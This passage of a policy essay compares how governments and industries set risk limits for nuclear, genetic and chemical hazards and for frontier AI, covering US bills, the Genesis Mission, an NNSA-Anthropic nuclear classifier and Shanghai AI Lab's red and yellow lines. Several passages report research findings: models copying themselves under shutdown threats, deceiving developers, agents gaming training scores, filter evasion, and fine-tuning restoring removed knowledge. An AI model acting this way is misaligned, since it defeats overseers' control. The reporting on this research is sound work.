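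Congress can evidently write a bill without a company's template, though it learned what the bill needed to cover partly from what companies had built. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated for months over the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they circulated as a discussion draft in June. LawAI reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan to join. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would license evaluators and set standards for them. Hashim considers it much stronger than Anthropic's text overall, though weaker on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

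A company can also influence a bill without drafting it. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing their own, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* …, which passed on reporting by Punchbowl. Disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company wanted developers to have to disclose their risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders. The disclosure requirement would have strengthened the law and removing the court-order power would have weakened it, so Anthropic was not simply trying to avoid regulation. The delay shows that senators from both parties were reluctant to go ahead without the consent of a company they meant to regulate.

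The leak weakened Anthropic's position. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that it promised changes within days. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the clauses overriding state law, and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds too. On 1 December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals for federal rules had little support outside the company.

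## Who set the limits for nuclear, genetic and chemical risks

Congress has not yet decided how much of the work of limiting AI to leave to companies. Governments and industries have divided this work in several ways for older technologies, and enough time has passed to see how some of those arrangements turned out. Nuclear weapons are the closest to a purely governmental case. Laboratories that the US government funded and directed built the first ones in secret and had no customers. Their scientists had to judge an extreme risk before anyone outside knew it existed.

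### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of a small group of physicists studying bomb designs under Robert Oppenheimer, noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than any previous event on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and their fusion might release enough energy to fuse the nuclei around them, so a single test could burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran that part of the project. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that the atmosphere could not ignite. It had looked possible only because Teller had started from very pessimistic assumptions.

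The calculation compares how fast fusion heats the air with how fast electrons in the hot air lose heat as radiation, most of which escapes. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. In a 1946 report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin deliberately exaggerated the gains and found that the losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, at a factor of about 1.6, above 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required completely burning more than a million kilograms of bomb material, while the bomb in the first test, in July 1945, contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The three physicists nevertheless called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

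Most people first heard of the problem in 1959, when a newspaper supplement published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. If her account is true, Compton chose a risk tolerance for all of humanity. The world had about 2.3 billion people during the project, so a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

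There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's number as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. The science writer Philip Ball noted in Nautilus that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place.

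Bethe was answering a question about physics, but the decision to test also depended on whether the physicists had calculated correctly, and Ord is less sure of that. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on the yield calculation than on the earlier one about the atmosphere, and they knew more by then.

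Suppose the ignition calculation had a one-in-100 chance of containing a serious mistake, and a mistake would have left a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The overall chance of disaster would then have been ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Nobody can use a calculation with a one-in-100 chance of being wrong to show that a risk is below three in a million, unless they also have reason to think a mistake would rarely lead to disaster.

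Secrecy made mistakes harder to catch. Ord points out that the calculation had less outside review than an ordinary academic paper, and that the reviewers inside the project wanted the bomb to work. The government kept the 1946 report secret until 1973. Ord suggests that even in wartime, the project could have assigned one team to argue against going ahead and a second group of physicists to work on the problem independently. Secrecy also meant that nobody could enforce the limit on others. A German test could have caused the same disaster, and the Americans could hardly warn the Germans without revealing that they were building a bomb.

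### Limits on accidental explosions

In the 1950s the armed forces began to ask how often a nuclear weapon might go off by accident. In a 1955 study, the Army tried to relate such explosions to the size and frequency of disasters the country had already suffered. Two years later Sandia, the government laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, used the study in a report. That report became public only after the journalist Eric Schlosser requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Federation of American Scientists has described the Army study as apparently unavailable, so the public may be unable to read the original reasoning about how many accidental nuclear explosions the government might tolerate.

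Weapons designers usually put the odds of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million, often without saying whether the figure applied to the whole stockpile or to each weapon each year. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s, so odds of one in a million per weapon per year meant a 3 percent chance of such an explosion every year.

In March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, which set requirements for nuclear weapons, specified limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in January 1968, and both crashes had scattered radioactive material. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) quotes Walske's letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons laboratories. The chance of an accidental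 nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and no more than one in a million per fire, crash or other abnormal event. Both limits covered faults in a weapon before it received the signal that prepares it for use, but not a mistaken order to launch.

A later study for Sandia found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in significant incidents between 1950 and March 1968. Nobody knew whether these weapons had met the new limit. If they had all only just met it, and each counted as one abnormal event, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion in those years would have been about one in 800.

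Walske did not say how the laboratories should reach these numbers. Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia, explains that testing can hardly ever confirm a failure rate of one in a million, because it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the factories would make for the weapons themselves. Sandia's engineers therefore placed two safety devices in series, each with no more than a one-in-1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent,

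1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

If one in 100 fires that defeat the first device also defeat the second, the chance that both fail is one in 100,000, ten times the limit. The engineers burned and crushed components to look for such links between failures, and found, for instance, that charring could turn a circuit board from an insulator into a conductor. They also designed some of the parts required for detonation to fail early in a fire, before the barriers around them gave way.

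In this case a government committee wrote the limit and had the power to make state laboratories apply it, which they did. But the limit covered only new and refurbished weapons, so older ones could stay in service without meeting it. State ownership did not remove the pressure to trade safety for performance. Sandia designed a bomb that would not detonate or spread plutonium even after a fall from 40,000 feet. It weighed three to four times as much as most hydrogen bombs, so a bomber could have carried fewer of them, and the government never built it. The Air Force's need for lighter bombs created much the same pressure that customers' annoyance with Heron's filters might create at a company.

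### An agency that promoted and regulated nuclear power

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* describes how these two jobs came into conflict. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the job of protecting the public, published the history in 2010.

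The worst conflict concerned the emergency cooling system, which is supposed to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. Around 1970, small-scale experiments at the commission's own test station in Idaho suggested that much of the water might never reach the core. The commission issued interim rules in 1971, but public hearings over the next two years revealed that several of its own experts thought the rules too weak. Until 1973, the commission also withheld a 1965 study by another of its laboratories that estimated far more deaths from a reactor accident than an earlier published study had.

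Government laboratories knew more about the danger than the nuclear companies did and raised it first, but they answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted the industry to grow. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The same conflict could arise with AI, because CAISI, the main American testing body, is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

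The new regulator did not publish a numerical risk tolerance until 1986. Under its safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's existing risk of sudden accidental death, and no more than 0.1 percent to local people's risk of dying from cancer. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about five in 10,000 a year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about five in ten million a year. Unlike Walske, the regulator explained its choice in public, and anyone could dispute the comparison. The goals guide the regulator's rules, but individual plants do not have to prove that they meet them.

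### Why reactor operators policed each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a similar valve failure, but without serious damage. The warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year.

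The institute sends experienced staff to inspect and rate each plant, and it circulates lessons from mishaps. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all. Rees describes annual meetings at which the institute's president showed the chief executives one another's ratings. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among peers who understood what it meant and had money at stake.

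The utilities had money at stake in one another's safety, partly because of the law. Since 1975, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its own insurance covers, the operators of all the others have had to contribute. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership of the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The utilities could share information about their failures freely because in 1979 most of them were regional monopolies and could not take each other's customers. The institute kept its reports private, which made staff more candid but left outsiders unable to check its judgement.

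Peer pressure still needed the backing of the state. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then sent a severe report to the owner's board, and top executives left the company. Rees treats the regulator's power to close a plant as essential to how the institute worked, since an operator that ignored its peers knew the regulator might step in.

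Emergency shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. This improvement can't all be attributed to the institute, because the regulator tightened its own rules over the same period and no comparable group of American reactors stayed outside the scheme. The institute and the regulator also didn't catch every problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, a few months after the regulator had let the company postpone an inspection.

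Heron's makers and their rivals have less of a stake in each other's safety. A disaster with one company's model might lead to harsh laws for all of them, but in the meantime its customers could move to a rival. No law makes AI companies pay for each other's accidents, and they have reasons to hide mishaps that would reveal how their models work.

### Genetic engineering and the limits of public money

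In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes for a toxin or a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, and most complied. The following February about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume.

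In June 1975, Berg and four other organisers published the summary statement, which sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with precautions. These ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and included using host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted some experiments to wait until better precautions existed. The scheme had the same structure as an AI company's if-then commitments. Both relied on expert judgement and contained no probabilities.

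In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines. An institution that broke them could lose its NIH grants, a serious threat to a university. After Martin Cline of the University of California tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients abroad in 1980, NIH cut his funding.

Companies took no NIH money, so the guidelines did not bind them. Most said they would comply anyway, for several reasons. Congress was considering bills to make the guidelines compulsory, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already made them compulsory for everyone in the city in 1977. The companies also recruited from university laboratories where the guidelines were normal practice, and they needed regulators to approve their drugs. NIH later let companies register their work voluntarily and protected their trade secrets.

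The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how much the wording of the guidelines mattered. In 1978 a Harvard team working with a natural human gene had to use a laboratory with the strictest containment, and flew to a British military site to find one. The new company Genentech and its academic partners won the race with a gene they built chemically, which the guidelines did not cover. AI developers can similarly get around thresholds for training computation without breaking any rule.

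Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH had a conflict of interest, since it funded the research it regulated, and critics said so at the time. The conflict did little harm because the experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared. NIH could relax the guidelines without waiting for Congress, and began doing so in 1978. If the fears had been justified, NIH would have had to restrain companies it did not pay. A government would have the same difficulty with frontier AI, which companies develop mainly with private money.

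### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to restrain itself without inspectors or penalties. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme with codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. Members reported their own progress, and the association did not publish individual companies' results. When Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not publicly expelled any member for ignoring the codes.

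King and Lenox assembled records on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They could compare members of the programme with non-members because American plants have to report their toxic chemical releases to the government. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size and line of business. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. They then asked whether members' scores improved faster than those of similar companies outside the programme.

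The study found no sign that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that joined had also tended to pollute more than expected before joining. This would be expected if some joined mainly for the reputation, knowing that nobody would check. The study could not rule out that the programme also led non-members to pollute less, which would have hidden part of its effect. It did not examine accidents.

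In two papers published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but cut their accidents by roughly two-thirds. The difference makes sense if companies mainly take care where they would suffer the harm themselves. An explosion wrecks a company's own plant, while pollution drifts over other people. An AI company would probably also guard against the theft of its models more readily than against a user's attack on strangers, although the low scores for protecting model weights suggest that companies have been slow to act even in their own interest.

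The association eventually required outside certification, whereas reactor operators had accepted outside inspection from the start. Each industry had organised itself after a disaster, partly to avoid stricter laws, but only the reactor operators faced ratings that affected their insurance premiums and a regulator that could shut them down.

### How far the comparisons hold

| Risk | Who wrote the limit | Who applied it | Who made others follow |
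|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Compton, if Buck's account is right | The bomb project's physicists | Nobody |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | A Defense Department committee | State weapons laboratories | The same committee, for new and refurbished weapons |
| Reactor accidents after 1979 | The regulator, with the industry's institute adding its own standards | Plant operators | The regulator, the institute and the insurer |
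| Genetic engineering | Scientists, then NIH | Laboratories | NIH for those it funded, and some cities for everyone |
| Chemical pollution and accidents | A trade association | Member companies | Nobody, until outside certification |

Many researchers doubt that such cases can teach much about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and collects the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is easy to copy and hard to detect, AI changes faster than nuclear technology did, and no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about AI's dangers. Governments also controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private companies dominate AI.

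The difference in ownership matters most here. Walske could impose limits by letter because the government owned the weapons and paid the laboratories. An official would need a law to do the same to Heron's makers. Hatz replies that comparing different cases can still be useful, since it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, including the talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Gibbons examines a comparison between the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. Gibbons accepts that it rightly draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much power. But a launch order kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through many users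 whom the company does not control, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful tool to the public.

This difference makes it hard to copy Walske's limits for deliberate misuse. Engineers can estimate the chance that a fire will defeat two of a warhead's safety devices by multiplying their failure rates, if the devices fail independently. That calculation does not work for Heron's two filters, because people who want a pathogen study them to find ways past. Once someone publishes a way past both, anyone who reads it is almost certain to get through, whatever earlier tests showed. Numerical limits are better suited to accidents, though even there they are hard to verify.

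A risk figure for AI needs to state what it covers, whether or not software resembles bombs. A one-in-500 chance per model is a different risk from a one-in-500 chance per company or per year. The case for outside review also applies to AI, because a company's trade secrets can keep critics away as effectively as wartime secrecy did. The physicists who checked the ignition calculation were honest and brilliant, but some of their successors still badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test.

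The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is relevant even if AI is nothing like a reactor, because the Commission judged the safety of a technology it wanted to succeed. Frontier companies are in that position now, and a government that built its own frontier model would be too, unless it gave the decision about risk to a separate body.

The contrast between the reactor operators and the chemical companies is harder to apply to AI, because the two industries differed in more than inspection and penalties. Reactor operators had few competitors, and everyone could see when one had a serious accident. AI companies look more like the chemical industry in these respects. The White House Accord gives them outside auditors, which Responsible Care at first lacked, but no penalties. Judging by this record, the audits will probably help most with risks that companies already have their own reasons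 to reduce.

No arrangement in the table made foreign governments follow it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If American companies already obeyed a costly limit, China would have less reason to dismiss the same limit as a way to keep it behind.

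## What state laboratories do in AI today

Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories that designed America's nuclear weapons, now also work on AI. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that they lead 13 projects in this federal AI programme, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. In 1968 a letter could set a limit on accidental nuclear explosions because government laboratories designed the warheads. State laboratories would have similar influence over AI if they built the most powerful models, or if companies depended on something only they could supply.

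### The Genesis Mission after one year

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Energy Department runs the program, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The American Institute of Physics reported that all 17 of the department's national laboratories take part. They are building a shared platform that IFP, a Washington policy institute, describes as combining datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories.

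The department's Genesis Mission began with $320 million for AI projects in December 2025, most of it for the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the mission had grown to $5 billion by July 2026, with several federal agencies contributing. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, disputes reports that the money comes out of the department's other research.

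The Genesis Mission chose 297 projects in its first year. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the last 12 large awards, which total $159 million. One team will build a software replica of a fusion machine to improve how it runs. Another will use AI to design and operate particle accelerators, and a third will design microchips that can survive in space. These awards average about $13 million, while a leading general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The mission as a whole could afford a frontier training run, but the department has spread the money across many scientific problems.

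Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that 11 corporate partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission in October. Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google are also contributing. The total is nearly half the mission's $5 billion, although the credits may cost the companies much less than their stated value. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply for funding, and more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the first 278 team awards.

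### Whose models the laboratories use

The national laboratories mostly depend on companies for general-purpose AI. According to Power Magazine, the laboratories contribute scientific expertise, unusual data and facilities such as X-ray sources, while companies contribute frontier models, computing power and speed. An earlier example of this arrangement is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, which grew out of a collection of protein structures started at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

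The laboratories also train models themselves, and Gil wants them to do more of it. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Gil counts "scientifically-tailored frontier models" among the most important results for judging the mission. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, the plan is to train language models on data from the laboratories' simulations so that the models can predict results that would otherwise take long calculations. Such a model might be the best in the world at fusion physics but far behind commercial systems in general ability. Building it would give the laboratories little experience in deciding whether to release a model like Heron.

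A narrow model can still be dangerous, especially in biology. If a national laboratory trained a model to design proteins, it would have to decide who could download it and whether to exclude data on toxins from its training. If the laboratory published a clear rule, companies and universities with similar models could copy it. This is probably the most direct way for the national laboratories to set a safety norm by building AI, but the norm would not cover the general-purpose models that worry people most.

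### The rules for using them

The executive order that created the Genesis Mission requires its platform to meet federal standards on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. These rules are meant to protect secrets and prevent intrusions, and they set no limit on how dangerous a model may be before a laboratory has to stop using it. The Department of Energy's public overview, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), describes the programme's scientific challenges, platform and partners but gives no capability threshold or risk tolerance for AI.

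When a chemist at a national laboratory uses an OpenAI model, OpenAI has chosen most of the safeguards. The laboratory can influence them only as a customer, and it has less influence than most customers because the Energy Department receives much of this computing as a contribution and so has less money to withhold. The department has more bargaining power through data and facilities that companies can't reproduce. For example, it could share accelerator data only with developers that let outsiders test their models. There is no sign that it has set such a condition.

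Like the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Energy would also have a conflict of interest in judging safety, because it would be evaluating the tools it depends on to keep its promise of doubling scientific productivity.

### Detecting questions about nuclear weapons

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has knowledge that AI companies need and cannot easily get. American law keeps most information about the design of nuclear weapons secret. To find out whether a model could help someone build a bomb, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct. A company without access to the secret information can't tell a useful answer from a plausible mistake, and it shouldn't publish its attempts to find out. Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024 and has said it did so because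 this information is sensitive.

The NNSA's staff first red-teamed Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous information out of them. After a year of red-teaming, the agency drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the list to train and test a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. This method lets the government tell Anthropic what a dangerous conversation looks like without revealing how to build a warhead.

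CDO Magazine (2025) reports that the developers first tested the classifier on 300 artificial prompts and that it sorted 96 percent of them correctly. BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* adds that it caught 94.8 percent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. If all these figures come from the same 300 prompts, the classifier made 12 mistakes, all of them dangerous questions that it missed. Those 12 would be 5.2 percent of the dangerous prompts, so the test would have included about 230 dangerous prompts and only about 70 harmless ones.

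Seventy harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-20 chance of raising no false alarms in such a test. False alarms matter because nearly everyone who asks an AI system about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or someone following the news. If a million conversations on nuclear subjects included ten dangerous ones, and the false alarm rate were only 1 percent, the classifier would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones, and somebody would have to sort through them.

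Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic in 2025, and BABL AI reports that it also performed well there. Its misses are harder to measure in real use than in the test, because an unflagged dangerous conversation looks like any other. Questions from people who want a weapon may also be more carefully worded than the artificial prompts in the test.

In this case the state defined what counts as a dangerous conversation, and Anthropic applies that definition, deciding how sensitive the classifier should be and what happens to users whose conversations it flags. Neither the state nor Anthropic has published how many dangerous conversations the classifier may acceptably miss, so there is no public risk tolerance to compare its measured performance with. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, which makes it easier for other developers to follow,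 but no law requires them to use anything similar.

Nuclear weapons suit this division of labour unusually well because a few governments hold most of the dangerous knowledge. But much of the virology that Heron learned is in published journals, and its makers can hire people who understand it. A government could still help by describing what real attackers have tried, but the company would need that help less than it would with nuclear weapons.

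### Red and yellow lines in Shanghai

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than its American counterparts and written general limits for frontier AI. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. They released it around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as China's flagship AI event.

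The framework sets red lines, which mark outcomes nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome. These lines divide models into three zones. A developer may release a green-zone model as usual, with continued monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. For a red-zone model, the developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk is low enough.

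The state-backed laboratory borrowed the idea of an advance threshold from an American company, Anthropic, and added its own outer limit. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier paper behind the laboratory's approach, introduced the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The title refers to the idea that safety and ability should advance at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph.

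To place a model, the framework's users consider where people will run it (for Heron, the filters and terms of access), who or what might cause harm with it (the thousand people who want to release a pathogen), and what it can do (the virology score). This is closer to a real estimate of risk than the virology score alone, but it requires intelligence about attackers.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied the lines to 18 models, none of which crossed a red line. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The laboratory develops its own models, the InternLM series, but included none of them.

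| Risk | Result for the 18 models in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Copying itself to other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deceiving its developers or users | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most possibly yellow |
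| Several AI systems colluding in fraud | Tested, but not given a zone |

For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and wanted a more detailed study of how an attack might happen before saying more. American companies reported similar results that year. Despite its state backing, the laboratory reached no clearer an answer than Anthropic had about its own model two months earlier.

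The laboratory also had little opportunity to apply its limits. The 18 models it tested were already available, and anyone could download 13 of them. A yellow result calls for controlled release, which was no longer possible for those 13. The laboratory had no authority over the foreign developers, and it published its results as research, not as orders to the Chinese developers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February, covering 13 newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and eight Chinese models, though none from DeepSeek. The researchers expanded the hacking tests to 32 simulated environments and tested whether a model would copy itself under repeated threats of shutdown. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. Training a model on data with 1 to 5 percent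 flawed examples was enough to make it dishonest on unrelated subjects.

This edition also tested remedies. One training method made models' opinions shift up to 62 percent less under another AI system's influence, without reducing the models' general capabilities. Telling AI agents to be careful gave only superficial protection against bad habits they picked up while working. A developer can use such findings without accepting anyone's red lines. Test methods are also easy to share. The laboratory ran some of its 2025 tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

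A second edition of the framework followed in July 2026, with red lines for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese companies had made safety promises before the laboratory published its framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments that a Chinese industry alliance had drawn up. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect their data and systems. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025.

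The Seoul promise to publish limits and keep to them is the one most like the laboratory's framework. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that had published such a policy by late that year, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates but none from China. Companies in the United States wrote the first frameworks and legislators followed them, whereas in China a state-backed laboratory published one while the leading companies still had none.

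The companies have since disclosed more about particular measures. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the makers of the Kimi models were curbing the models' use for hacking. It also covered DeepSeek's methods for stopping AI agents from gaming the scores used in training. Such measures may make a model safer, but outsiders cannot tell from them at what point the company would hold a model back.

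Employees of the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax have also contributed to a report with stronger recommendations, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). It recommends that developers set capability thresholds before releasing a model that could do widespread and irreversible harm, and it calls for checks on whether companies carry out their safety commitments. The report states that it does not represent the position of any institution, so none of these companies has to act on it.

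### Whether a company has adopted the laboratory's limits

Z.ai has come closest. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai first gave access to vetted security partners. OpenAI had slowed work on Astra over similar abilities a week earlier, but that does not prove that Z.ai copied it.

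Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking. Z.ai could no longer require registration once it had published the weights. The delay gave defenders a short head start and the company a last chance to change its mind. The laboratory's second edition had appeared only weeks before, but there is no sign that Z.ai was applying the laboratory's yellow line.

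The connection became explicit in November, when *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopted the laboratory's red and yellow lines and adjusted them for models that anyone can download. Five of its authors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai.

The adaptation is substantial, because publishing the weights removes most of a developer's controls. If Heron's makers published its weights, people could run the model without its filters, and the yearly chance of an attack would rise from about one in 500 back to one in 100. Without filters, the chance would stay at one in 500 only if the model no more than doubled each would-be attacker's chance of success, whereas the filtered Heron could raise it tenfold. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a downloadable model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability. They also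 recommend testing it in the most dangerous form a well-funded team could produce.

Safeguards built into a model help only partly. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored dangerous knowledge that a model had been made to forget. Leaving such knowledge out of the original training data works better, but a user can still supply it from another source. A model in the yellow zone should therefore go first to selected researchers, or stay on the company's servers while the company considers publishing the weights. If a model is in the red zone, the company should suspend the release. If the company discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

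Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. This could weaken the limits over time, because as closed models improve, an ability that once required intensive checks would require only light ones. Ziosi and colleagues warned about this gradual build-up of risk. To guard against it, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

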